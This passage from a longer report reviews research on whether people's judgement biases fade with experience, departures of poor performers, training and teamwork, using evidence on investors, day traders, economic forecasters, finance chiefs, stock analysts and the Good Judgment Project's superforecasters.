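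They then ranked investors by the strength of the effect and compared the rankings in successive years. The correlation was 0.364, where 1 would mean that every investor kept the same rank and 0 that one year's rank did not predict the next. Estimates for a single year are noisy, so the underlying habit is probably more stable than this figure suggests. That stability makes selection possible, because departures can lower a group's bias permanently only if the investors who leave would have remained more biased than those who stay.

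Each additional year of experience was associated with a fall of about 4% in the disposition effect. If the 4% applies to *β* in the formula above, the effect would take 17 years to halve, and a starting ratio of 2.9 would fall to 1.7 in that time.

The 72% from China doesn't contradict this, because it describes people who had taken more than 40 positions. The median Chinese investor took seven in less than two years, which falls in the second row of the table. At that point, the reluctance to sell losers had fallen by 11%, and the eagerness to sell winners by 2 or 3%. At the Finnish rate, the reduction over two years would be 8%. The two studies measured slightly different things, but in both, an ordinary investor changes little in a couple of years.

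Number of trades may matter more than time. The trading-psychology blog TraderFeed, in *Research With Practical Relevance* (2008), summarised a later revision of the Finnish study, in which skill depended on how many trades a person had made and not on how many years he had been trading. This revision put the ratio at 2.8. It also contained evidence that the bias goes with poor results. Shares bought by the investors with the weakest disposition effect gained an average of 0.46% over the next 30 days, while those bought by the investors with the strongest lost 0.54%. (The disposition effect concerns selling, so a difference in what people buy suggests that biased investors were also worse at choosing shares.)

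### How much survives the corrections

In their 2007 draft, Seru and his co-authors wrote that correcting for survivorship barely changed their estimates. They put much more emphasis on investors who quit in the published article, where they distinguish investors who become better at trading from those who realise that they are bad at it and stop. They attribute "a substantial part" of overall learning to the second group and conclude that earlier studies significantly overestimated how fast investors improve.

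The two statements could both be true because they are about different quantities. The draft's remark was about the yearly fall in bias among investors who kept trading. Correcting for survivorship changes that figure only if the investors who quit would have improved at a different rate, or if they quit because of an unusually bad year. The published conclusion was about overall learning, which also includes the improvement in the group's average when poor traders leave. That improvement can be large even if the yearly figure needs no correction. In the earlier example of 100 overseers, the draft's remark corresponds to the half-point improvement of those who stayed, and the published conclusion to the whole fall of 1.66 points.

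The revisions may also have changed the estimates, since the researchers came to measure experience by trades as well as years. The published abstract gives neither a yearly rate of learning nor the percentage that comes from investors who stop trading. The safest reading is that some individual learning remains after correcting for those departures, at a few per cent a year if the draft's estimate holds.

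| Investors | What was measured | Change with experience, uncorrected | After correction for who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese shareholders | Reluctance to sell losers | Falls by 72% by the 41st position | No correction |
| Chinese shareholders | Eagerness to sell winners | Falls by 31% by the 41st position | No correction |
| Finnish shareholders | Disposition effect | Falls by about 4% a year | Almost the same, in the 2007 draft |
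| Currency traders | Chance of a profitable month | Mostly appears to improve | About 6% lower after 100 active days |

The last row concerns profits, so it does not contradict the others. A trader could overcome the disposition effect and still lose money, for example by trading too often and paying too much in costs.

### Day traders who lose and stay

If much of a group's improvement comes from traders leaving, bad traders must be under strong pressure to leave. The best evidence on this comes from Taiwan. *Learning fast or slow*, by Barber, Lee, Liu, Odean and Zhang, used the stock exchange's complete records from 1992 to 2006 to study day traders, people who buy and sell the same share on the same day. In an average month there were almost 140,000 of them, nearly 1% of adults.

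Among people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still day trading after one year, 24% after two and 15% after three. The researchers counted people as having quit if they made no day trades for 12 months in a row. Only heavy losses made quitting much more likely. Compared with traders who were just in profit, those who lost between 0.25% and 0.30% a day were 6% more likely to quit at any given time, while those who lost between 0.85% and 0.90% were 72% more likely to. The most successful traders were also somewhat more likely to quit than those near break-even, so quitting removed some of the best traders as well as the worst.

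Among traders with at least 50 days of experience, 95.3% of those who had lost money overall traded again within the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those who had made money. The researchers conclude that losers persist at nearly the same rate as winners. But they repeated this comparison every month, so small differences add up. If these rates stayed constant, about 56% of the losers and 64% of the winners would still be trading a year later.

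Even so, quitting does little to raise the share of winners. Among traders with only 10 to 49 days of trading, about 6.6% of losers and 5.4% of winners quit each month. Suppose 10% of a new group are winners and nobody's ability changes. After a year at these rates, more than half of the group will have left, but winners will make up only about 11% of those who remain.

Even among traders with the longest careers (400 or more days of day trading), only 9% in an average month had made money over their careers after costs. Day traders as a group lost money after costs in each of the 15 years. People with a history of losses accounted for about three quarters of the volume.

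Some traders did have lasting skill. Each day, the researchers sorted people by how often they had day traded over the previous 365 days and by whether they had made a profit. Only those who had made money and had traded on more than 40 days could be expected to cover their costs. They were less than 3% of the people day trading on an average day and accounted for just under 10% of the volume. As a group, losing traders with more than 80 days of experience made money on only 920 of 3,728 days.

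These findings count against a suggestion by Seru and colleagues that people who trade heavily may be acting rationally because they expect to learn from it. An earlier draft of *Learning fast or slow* explains the problem with an example. Every year 21 people start trading, and one of them has skill. The other 20 lose a dollar each and quit within the year, while the skilled one earns a dollar a year for ten years. After a decade, 10 of the 30 active traders have skill, so trading looks much more promising than it is for a beginner, whose chance of being skilled is 1 in 21. On average, each entrant loses about 48 cents over a career. If traders lose money as a group, the average person shouldn't start, even to find out whether they are good.

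It is less clear why so many traders who lose money keep trading. They may be overconfident, or they may enjoy trading enough to accept the losses, and the researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Although these traders could see their results every day and lost their own money when they were wrong, departures did little to separate good traders from bad ones. Departures will probably do even less among overseers, whose employers bear the cost of their mistakes.

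### What investors learn from their results

Investors in India also appear to learn, but how their behaviour changes depends on how their investments turn out. *Getting Better* (Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish, 2013) found that more experienced investors traded less and had a weaker disposition effect. Selection alone could explain this, as in China. But the paper also found that investors reduced a habit after it had cost them money, whether it was frequent trading, the disposition effect or holding too few different shares. This is harder to explain by people leaving the market, because it concerns how investors respond to their own results.

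They interpret this as reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has paid off and drop what has not. Such learning can strengthen a bad habit that is profitable for a while. In a later version of the study, *Getting Better or Feeling Better?* (2014), Campbell and his co-authors report that investors traded more after high trading profits. An investor who trades too much in a rising market may therefore end up trading even more.

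Reinforcement might explain why the Chinese investors became much less reluctant to sell losers but stayed eager to sell winners. If a losing share keeps falling, its owner sees the loss grow in her account. If a winner keeps rising after she sells it, she misses out on just as much money, but the share is no longer in her account and she remembers a successful sale. Feng and Seasholes tested a different explanation, that investors take their losses all at once, and found no sign of it in the trades. They also found that investors often returned to shares they had owned before. For example, none of the 12 investors who took exactly 25 positions traded 25 different stocks. This suggests that at least some investors keep watching shares they have sold, which weakens the reinforcement explanation.

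The disposition effect can also distort an investor's view of her own ability. Suppose she buys ten shares for €100 each. Five rise to €110 and five fall to €90, so overall she has gained nothing. If she sells the five winners and keeps the rest, every sale she has made is profitable. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (2026) tested whether investors at a Dutch bank and participants in experiments judge themselves by the sales they have made. In both groups, those who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their investment ability. In the experiments, this also led them to take more risk.

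The researchers in Taiwan had to avoid the same mistake when they measured performance. If they had counted only trades closed within the day, traders who sold their winners and held on to their losers would have looked better than those who sold at random. They therefore valued every open position at the day's closing price. An investor who wants to know how good she is needs to value her whole portfolio in a similar way, and most people probably don't.

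Memory adds to the distortion. In the experiments in *Investor Memory* (2025), participants remembered too many of their investments' gains and too few of the losses. Relying on those memories made them overconfident and too optimistic about their investments, and led them to reinvest too much in them.

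## What repeated surveys show about professional forecasters

Professional forecasters get clearer feedback on their judgement than investors, who have to work out how good theirs is from a changing portfolio and an unreliable memory. A forecaster writes down a number, and some months later a statistical office or a stock exchange publishes the correct one. The organisers of a few surveys have asked the same economists and executives the same questions for years, so researchers can check whether people lose their biases as the outcomes come in.

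### Economists who are too sure

Economists have answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1968. They forecast growth and inflation, and they also assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as a 40% chance of inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* covers 16,559 of these forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. They were overconfident by 30 points, compared with 2.1 points in the tournament on world events. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

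The forecasts were not systematically optimistic or pessimistic, but the forecasters were overconfident, and experience did not correct this. More experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more overconfident, because their confidence exceeded that of newcomers by more than their accuracy did. For example, if a newcomer is 50% confident and right 20% of the time, and a veteran is 60% confident and right 25% of the time, the newcomer is overconfident by 30 percentage points and the veteran by 35.

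Overconfidence also depends on how far ahead people forecast. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed describes how he and his co-authors analyzed the same survey from 1982 to 2022. They divided each forecaster's squared error by the variance that her own probabilities implied. The ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between 2 and 4, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below 1, so forecasters were underconfident. These estimates are rough, and for inflation the margin of error included 1 at every horizon.

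Del Negro also found large, lasting differences in how much uncertainty forecasters expressed. Some forecasters' uncertainty about growth, measured as a standard deviation, was below one percentage point in most years, while others' was often above two. Those who expressed little uncertainty in one survey tended to do so in later ones. A forecaster's confidence is therefore partly a stable trait, and the survey's average confidence can change when forecasters join or leave.

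### Whether newcomers catch up

Clements studied this turnover in the 96 surveys from 1991 to 2014. About 39 people answered each survey, of whom on average 1.4 were answering for the first time and 1.4 for the last. He scored their probabilities with the ranked probability score, which resembles the Brier score but penalizes a forecaster more for putting probability far from the outcome. Lower scores are better. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, a forecaster who put 50% on the range from 2% to 3% and 50% on 1% to 2% scores 0.25. If she had put the second 50% on 0% to 1% instead, she would score 0.5.

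Newcomers forecast growth as well as others, but Clements found that both newcomers and leavers gave less accurate probabilities for inflation. The squared errors of leavers' last forecasts of current-quarter growth were also about 50% larger than other forecasters'.

When Clements allowed for individual fixed effects, the leavers' disadvantage on inflation probabilities disappeared. Leavers had apparently been somewhat less accurate all along, rather than getting worse towards the end. The newcomers' disadvantage weakened, and remained statistically significant only when he assumed slow learning, with a tenth of the gap closing after each response. At that rate, a newcomer needs about seven quarterly responses to close half of it. This is modest evidence that individuals learn to state probabilities better. Clements warns that with so few newcomers it is hard to separate the effect of being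 new from lasting differences between people.

Departures can't have improved the panel's accuracy much either. If 3.6% of members leave each quarter and their squared errors are 50% larger than everyone else's, their departure reduces the average squared error by just under 2%, before any newcomers arrive.

Besides accuracy, Clements checked whether forecasts tended to be too high or too low, and found little bias for experience to correct. Forecasts of inflation a year ahead were just over a tenth of a percentage point too high on average, and newcomers' average errors were about the same as those of established members.

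In most quarters, newcomers did express more uncertainty than established members, spreading their probabilities more widely for both growth and inflation. In fourth-quarter surveys, for example, the variance of their inflation forecasts was 0.24 higher, against a usual level of 0.49. The forecasts Clements studied were for the current year, and over such short horizons the panel as a whole exaggerates its uncertainty, so the established members' greater confidence was probably an improvement. For forecasts more than a year ahead, where forecasters are already too sure, the same confidence would make the forecasts worse.

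Errors that average zero can also follow a pattern. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie split each change in a forecast into a part explained by public information and a remainder, which they interpret as a response to private information. On that interpretation, forecasters overreacted to their private information. They also stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs. The garden-furniture planner would make the first mistake if she gave too much weight to her own feeling about the spring.

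### Whether some forecasters are reliably worse

Selection can improve a panel only if some members are consistently worse than others, and economists disagree about whether any are. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) reviews the earlier tests. In one, D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan randomly reassigned forecasts among 309 members of the US survey to see how much their records would differ by luck alone. Most members' actual records differed no more than that, although a small group performed very poorly. If that result is right, a panel improves when this group leaves but gains almost nothing from later departures.

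Rich and Tracy found larger differences in a similar survey run by the European Central Bank, but the ranking of the forecasters changed with conditions. They related each person's error to the average error of everyone who answered the same survey:

person's error = *α* + *λ* × average error

If everyone is equally good, *α* is 0 and *λ* is 1 for each person. Suppose the average squared error is 1 in a calm year and 4 in a volatile one. A forecaster with *α* = −0.5 and *λ* = 1.25 has squared errors of 0.75 in the calm year and 4.5 in the volatile one. Another with *α* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.75 has squared errors of 1.25 and 3.5. An employer who dismissed the second forecaster after several calm years would keep the one who does worse in volatile years. Veterans may therefore be people who suited past conditions, and their records may be a poor guide to how they will do when conditions change.

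### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The best evidence on how people respond to their own misses comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of chief financial officers. The officers forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, 80% of returns should fall between the two.

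Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) found in *Managerial Miscalibration* that actual stock market returns fell within financial executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36.3% of the time in surveys from 2001 to 2011, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns covered 42.2 points. Executives who gave ranges that were too narrow for the market also did so for their own companies' projects.

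*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 14,800 forecasts and followed individual executives from one forecast to the next. Returns fell inside the executives' ranges 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24% of the time in the surveys after mid-2011. The executives' bias was in making their ranges too narrow, not in optimism or pessimism, since their average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%.

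Executives did respond to their mistakes. In 4,643 cases, the researchers could observe a range, the outcome and the same person's range a year later. After a miss, executives widened their ranges by 2.0 points on average, from 12.3 points. They would have needed ranges 40.6 points wide to match the history of the market. Executives whose range had contained the outcome narrowed their next range by 5.6 points. Since about 70% of the ranges missed, the two responses roughly cancelled out, and the average range hardly changed.

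Part of this could be regression to the mean, because a range that happens to be wide is more likely to contain the outcome, and the same executive will probably give a narrower one next time anyway. Boutros and colleagues checked for this and still found that executives learned from their misses. But half of those who missed did not widen their ranges. Among those who did, the next range contained the outcome 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the others.

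The executives with the narrowest ranges learned least. The table groups them by their average range over their first four forecasts and shows how they responded to later misses.

| Initial range | Widening after a miss | As a share of the group's average range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.3 points | 3.2% |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points | 8.4% |
| Over 20 points | 7.4 points | 23.7% |

Learning also faded with repetition. Executives who missed on their first response widened their ranges by about 3 points, but by the ninth response they no longer did so. The executive with the longest record answered 44 times, starting with a range 5 points wide. The average width rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and stayed there. Three others answered more than 40 times and gave even narrower ranges.

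Boutros and colleagues show that this slowdown can occur even if people update their beliefs rationally. In their model, an executive holds a belief about how much the market varies, and the strength of that belief is equivalent to having seen *n* past returns. After each new return, the belief becomes

new variance = (*n* × old variance + squared surprise) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose she believes the standard deviation is 5.5 points, which implies a range of about 14.6 points, and the market then does 20 points worse than she expected. Her new range is 21.2 points if *n* is 10 and 15.4 points if *n* is 100. Each year adds 1 to *n*, even if the market does what she expected, so the same surprise changes her range less than it would have earlier.

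In the model, she can still learn. If *n* starts at 100 and the market's true standard deviation is 17.1 points, her range should reach about 19.5 points after ten years. That is less than half of what she needs, and ten years is a long time to spend in one job. The paper does not claim that executives actually do this calculation.

Selection hardly helped either. Executives who had returned after seeing the outcome of an earlier forecast gave an average range of 15.6 points, compared with 13.7 points for forecasts with no such follow-up. People who stop answering a survey may stay in their jobs, so this comparison is little evidence about who leaves the profession. Promotion could even favour overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take more risks and so end up either at the top or dismissed. For example, if overconfident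 managers gain or lose 10% with equal chances, cautious ones gain or lose 1%, and a company promotes anyone who gains more than 5%, then everyone it promotes will be overconfident.

### Managers who misremember their results

Finance chiefs know how the market did, but they may not remember what they forecast a year earlier. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers at a chain of food and drink shops, who could hardly avoid knowing their own results. Every quarter the company ranked the managers against each other, and each manager received the complete ranking and discussed it with a senior manager. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary.

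Late in 2015, the researchers asked more than 200 of these managers which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in. The researchers paid about $22 for a correct answer and promised not to show the answers to the company. A third of the managers predicted the top fifth, and about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. The researchers then used past rankings to estimate what each manager should have predicted. By that standard, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident.

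Overconfidence was about as common and as large among managers with a lot of experience as among those with less. New managers' results usually improved over their first couple of months, so they were learning to run a shop better, but they did not become more realistic about how they compared with other managers. The researchers recorded predictions only once, though, so managers leaving could be hiding some individual learning.

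Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so a company that dismissed people for poor results would not be especially likely to dismiss the overconfident ones.

The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank from a quarter whose results they had received about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Managers who had ranked near the top remembered accurately. When the others misremembered, they usually recalled a better rank than they had achieved, and managers with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter. Huffman and colleagues interpret this as motivated belief, meaning that people distort their memories because they want to think well of themselves. A model with biased memories fit the data, while one in which managers learned rationally from accurate memories did not. The study can't show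 that the false memories caused the overconfidence, because a wish to feel competent could have produced both.

### The dispute over stock analysts

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerages, might be expected to learn more than most forecasters because they repeatedly forecast the same companies' earnings and see the results every quarter. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1997), in *Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?*, found that analysts became more accurate about a company the longer they had followed it. Clement (1999), in *Analyst Forecast Accuracy*, compared analysts forecasting the same company's earnings in the same year and found that those with more experience were more accurate, as were those who worked for large brokerages or covered fewer companies.

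In *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999) questioned whether this was learning by doing. Analysts who forecast a company badly may drop it or lose their jobs, so those with long experience of it may always have been good. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences of this kind, analysts no longer became more accurate with experience. The currency traders' apparent improvement had also disappeared after this kind of adjustment.

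The dispute matters less to employers than it seems, because both sides measured the size of forecasters' errors. An analyst whose errors shrink can still be too optimistic on average, and she may have good reasons to be.

### When a biased forecast pays

All the explanations so far assume that people say what they believe, but analysts often have reasons not to. Their employers earn commissions when customers buy shares, and may also earn fees from the companies the analysts cover. An analyst who publishes pessimistic forecasts may lose access to a company's managers. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than their peers were more likely to move to a better brokerage, even after allowing for accuracy. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell, their careers depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

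Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn 100 cents a share. If she publishes a forecast *s* cents higher, she gains 4*s* units of goodwill and loses *s*² units of reputation. Her net gain, 4*s* − *s*², is largest when *s* is 2, so she publishes 102. Practice may make her estimates more precise, but she will still publish forecasts that are 2 cents too high.

Feedback can't remove this bias because the forecaster already knows about it. Her employer could halve it by doubling the penalty for exaggeration. Experience might even increase it, if she learns that optimism is rewarded more than she thought.

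Incentives probably don't explain the other biases in this section, because the forecasters had little to gain from exaggerating. Members of the US survey answer anonymously, finance chiefs don't have to give their names, and the shop managers earned money for predicting their rank correctly.

An overseer's bias could be of either kind. If the planner's colleagues complain whenever garden chairs sell out but never mention unsold stock, she has good reason to raise every forecast, and more experience will only make that reason clearer to her. Her employer could find out by asking her for a second, confidential estimate and rewarding her only for its accuracy, much as Huffman and colleagues did with the shop managers. If that estimate is no longer too high, she already knows how many chairs to expect, and the company needs to change what it rewards.

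## What forecasting tournaments show about practice, training and selection

The tournament that Moore and colleagues studied ran from 2011 to 2015, and its forecasters had little reason to say anything they didn't believe. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) paid five university-based research groups to recruit volunteers, collect their probabilities for world events and combine them into daily forecasts, which IARPA scored for accuracy. One group, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. The project also ran experiments on its volunteers, which makes it possible to study practice, training and selection separately.

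### How the Good Judgment Project worked

Volunteers completed about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start. About once a week, they received four or five new questions with checkable answers, such as whether the EU would officially make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011. IARPA avoided events that it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked.

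Once ten questions had closed, the project ranked people on leaderboards by their average Brier scores, which it updated whenever another question closed. Volunteers who made enough forecasts received $150 or $250 a year, however accurate they were, so the reward for accuracy was mostly prestige. Anyone who skipped a question got their group's median score for it on the leaderboard, so people had reason to answer only when they expected to beat the median. Overseers can rarely skip questions this way, because they have to deal with whatever the system proposes.

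*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which the project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of up to 25 (15 in the second year), whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. The project also randomly chose who received a training module of up to an hour at the start of the year. Because assignment was random, the trained and untrained groups contained the same kinds of people at the start, which removes the main difficulty with the studies of investors and economists.

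The module taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for their own biases. One exercise dealt with the chance that the Saudi monarchy would collapse. If the king has a 25% chance of dying within the period, and the chance of collapse is 20% if he dies and 10% if he lives, the overall chance of collapse is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 10% = 12.5%. Trainees also answered 30 true-or-false questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then learned how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

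At the end of each year, the project promoted the top 2% of its forecasters to elite teams and called them superforecasters. The first time, it chose 60 people, five from each of twelve experimental conditions, and put them in five teams of twelve.

### Three years of practice

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that the volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers were overconfident by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 30 points for the economists in the US survey and 9 points in a review of laboratory studies. The volunteers did worst when they were certain. Outcomes they gave a 100% chance happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes they gave a 95% chance.

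More years in the tournament did not improve calibration. Forecasters with one, two and three years of participation had similar calibration curves, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Neither learning nor departures seem to have had much effect on calibration.

There was little overconfidence overall, but people who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points, so they had some room to improve. They also saw the same kind of scores as everyone else. If they had learned from practice what others learned from the training module, the gap between trained and untrained people would have narrowed over time, but Moore and colleagues found no sign of that.

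The result on tenure is less certain because the researchers left the superforecasters out of their data for the second and third years. The superforecasters had practised for at least a year, and far more than anyone else. Moore and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that 64 superforecasters made an average of 809 forecasts each in the second year, against 88 to 126 in the other groups studied. At those rates, the 64 made about 30% of all the forecasts.

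The effect of leaving out promoted forecasters depends on whether one averages overconfidence over people or over forecasts. Suppose the project promotes 7 of 100 returning forecasters, and those seven are not overconfident on average, while the other 93 are overconfident by 3 points. Leaving out the seven raises the average per person only from 2.8 to 3. But if the seven make 30% of the forecasts, leaving them out raises the average per forecast from 2.1 to 3. A comparison of novices and veterans that leaves them out could therefore miss a real improvement among the people who forecast most.

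The paper is also inconsistent about whether forecasters improved within a year. In the results, the researchers report that calibration improved between the beginning and end of a tournament year, but in discussing limitations they write that they found no evidence of improvement over a year or over all three. In the first month of the first year, forecasters were 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. The gap shrank from 2 points to 0.3, but this doesn't show whether forecasters improved, because the questions had changed and people find a question easier when it is about to close. When the researchers followed questions from opening to closing, confidence and accuracy rose together and the gap between them remained.

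They also speculate that practice may have helped while the effect of training wore off, so that the two cancelled out. That could have happened only among trained forecasters. If practice had helped, the untrained forecasters would have become better calibrated and caught up with the trained ones, but they didn't.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, offers a small piece of evidence that practice helps. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, the correlation between forecasters' intelligence and their results fell over time, and Tetlock took this to mean that practice was helping average forecasters too. But the correlation could also fall without anyone learning, if less intelligent forecasters with poor scores left and those who remained were more alike in intelligence.

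Most of the project's other comparisons can't show whether everyone improved. Because people chose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues scored each forecaster relative to others on the same question. This stops people from scoring well by picking easy questions, but relative scores don't change if all forecasters improve at the same rate.

### What an hour of training did

Training had a larger effect on overconfidence than years of practice did.

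| Condition | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8. Untrained team members were right 2.2 points more often than untrained people working alone, and were slightly more confident. Training reduced overconfidence by 2.3 points and teamwork reduced it by 1.5. Together they reduced it by 3.6, nearly the sum of the separate effects. The evidence for training is firmer, because the difference between untrained teams and untrained individuals was not statistically significant.

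The benefit of training lasted the whole year, which surprised Moore and colleagues because earlier studies had found that training effects faded and did not carry over well to other tasks. They think that continuing to see their scores may have helped trained forecasters keep what they had learned. The experiment can't show whether the benefit of an hour of training would last among people who never find out how their judgements turned out.

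The tournament module taught people how to state probabilities, and they then spent months stating them. Training would not necessarily help with other biases, and the 2010 review of complacency concluded that it does not prevent automation bias.

The teams were also unusual. Group discussion often makes people more overconfident, especially when the most confident members have the most influence. The project's team members were strangers who met only online, and their only goal was to forecast accurately. They had no need to get along or impress a manager, and the project encouraged them to challenge each other. Overseers who share an office and a boss may not argue so freely.

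### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues built a model to find out whether training, teamwork and promotion had improved accuracy through less bias, less noise or better information. They call it the BIN model, after its three components. Every event in the model has a hidden score, which adds up all the signals for and against it, and the event happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals and also reacts to some irrelevant ones. Her own score for the event, *Z*, can therefore differ from the true score in several ways:

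- Bias (*μ*) is the difference between her average score and the true average.
- Information (*γ*) is the covariance between her scores and the true ones. It runs from 0, if she knows nothing, to 1, if she knows everything.
- Noise (*δ*) is the rest of the variance in her scores, which has nothing to do with the truth.

She then states the probability Φ(*Z* / √(1 − *γ*)), where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The formula assumes that she is unaware of her bias and noise, because otherwise she would correct for them. The researchers use many forecasts and outcomes to estimate the values of *μ*, *γ* and *δ* that best fit each of two groups.

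To give bias a direction, they reworded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They then looked at the forecasts that stood 30 days before each outcome was known. When they compared superforecasters with untrained people working alone, the superforecasters had a bias of −0.09 and noise of 0.28, and the untrained group had a bias of 0.36 and noise of 1.02. These estimates imply that the superforecasters gave changes an average probability of about 21% and the untrained group about 37%. Only about 20% of the changes happened.

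Dividing an improvement among the three components requires care because each one's effect depends on the others. Suppose an event has even odds and a forecaster says 0% or 100% at random. Her average Brier score is 0.5. If she loses the noise, she says 50% every time and her score falls to 0.25. If she then gains perfect information, it falls to 0. In the other order, gaining the information leaves her score at 0.5 because the noise still overwhelms it, and removing the noise then lowers the score to 0. Satopää and colleagues average each component's effect over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In this example, it attributes 0.375 of the improvement to noise and 0.125 to information.

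The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
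| Superforecasters and trained regular teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 33.3% |
| Superforecasters and untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 46.6% |

The designers intended the training to remove biases, but more than 80% of its benefit came from reducing noise. Teamwork reduced bias more clearly, and this accounted for a quarter to a third of its benefit. Under the model, the probability that teams were less biased than individuals is at least 99%. The probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained regular teams is only 73%, so the 10% in the table is a rough figure.

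These results seem to contradict Moore and colleagues, who found that training mainly reduced overconfidence, but the difference comes from how the BIN model defines bias. In that model, bias means expecting too much or too little change. Overconfidence counts as a kind of noise, even though it is also error in a consistent direction.

Random scatter makes people overconfident. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and a forecaster says 90% half the time and 50% half the time, at random. Her forecasts average 70%, which is correct. When she says 90%, she is right 70% of the time. When she says 50%, she favours neither outcome, so she counts as right half the time. Overall she is right 60% of the time, 10 points below her average confidence. If she learned to say 70% every time, the overconfidence would disappear. An employer may therefore be able to reduce overseers' overconfidence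 by making their judgements more consistent, but this would not correct a planner whose sales forecasts are always 3% too high.

The model estimates one level of bias for a whole group, so it can't show whether any one person's bias fell. Its noise term may also absorb errors that the model describes badly, though the researchers recovered the right values when they tested the model on simulated data.

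### How far the best should have fallen back

Promoted forecasters ought to do worse the following year because of regression to the mean. People at the top have usually had better luck than average, and on average only their skill carries over. This makes the effect of any promotion scheme hard to judge.

One can calculate how far they should fall. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are at least 2.05 standard deviations better than average. Their average lead is the height of the curve at that point divided by the share of people beyond it, 0.0484 / 0.02, or about 2.4 standard deviations. Then

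expected lead next year = correlation between the two years × this year's lead

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary of the project's papers, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' scores in one year and the next. If scores were all luck, the correlation would be 0 and the top 2% would lose their lead. At 0.65, they should lead by about 1.6 standard deviations in the next year, a third less than before. That would put their average score near the boundary of the top 6%. On the same assumptions, only a little over a quarter of them would reach the top 2% again.

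The superforecasters did much better than that. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they regressed to the mean in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by members of the same team, reports that the superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years running, over hundreds of questions. AI Impacts reports that they typically stayed in the top 2%.

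If they kept their full lead of 2.4, the skill they already had would account for 1.6 of it, and something that changed after their promotion would account for the other 0.8. But the correlation for all forecasters may be too low for this group, because the best forecasters answered unusually many questions, and luck averages out over more questions. If their own correlation was 0.85, existing skill would account for 2.1 of the lead, leaving only 0.3 to explain.

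### Whether elite teams changed their members

Promotion to superforecaster changed several things at once, and for most people one of them was joining a team. Three of the twelve first-year conditions involved teams, and five people came from each condition, so 45 of the first 60 superforecasters had not worked in a team before. They would probably have improved somewhat on any team, because even regular teams cut Brier scores by 14% to 18%.

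Superforecasters also worked much harder than other forecasters. Mellers and colleagues found that in the second year they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question and answered 95 questions, while forecasters on regular teams made 1.6 predictions per question and answered 61. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that they were also more likely to share news and ask their teammates questions. Their new title may have motivated them, or the project may have picked people who would have worked as hard without it.

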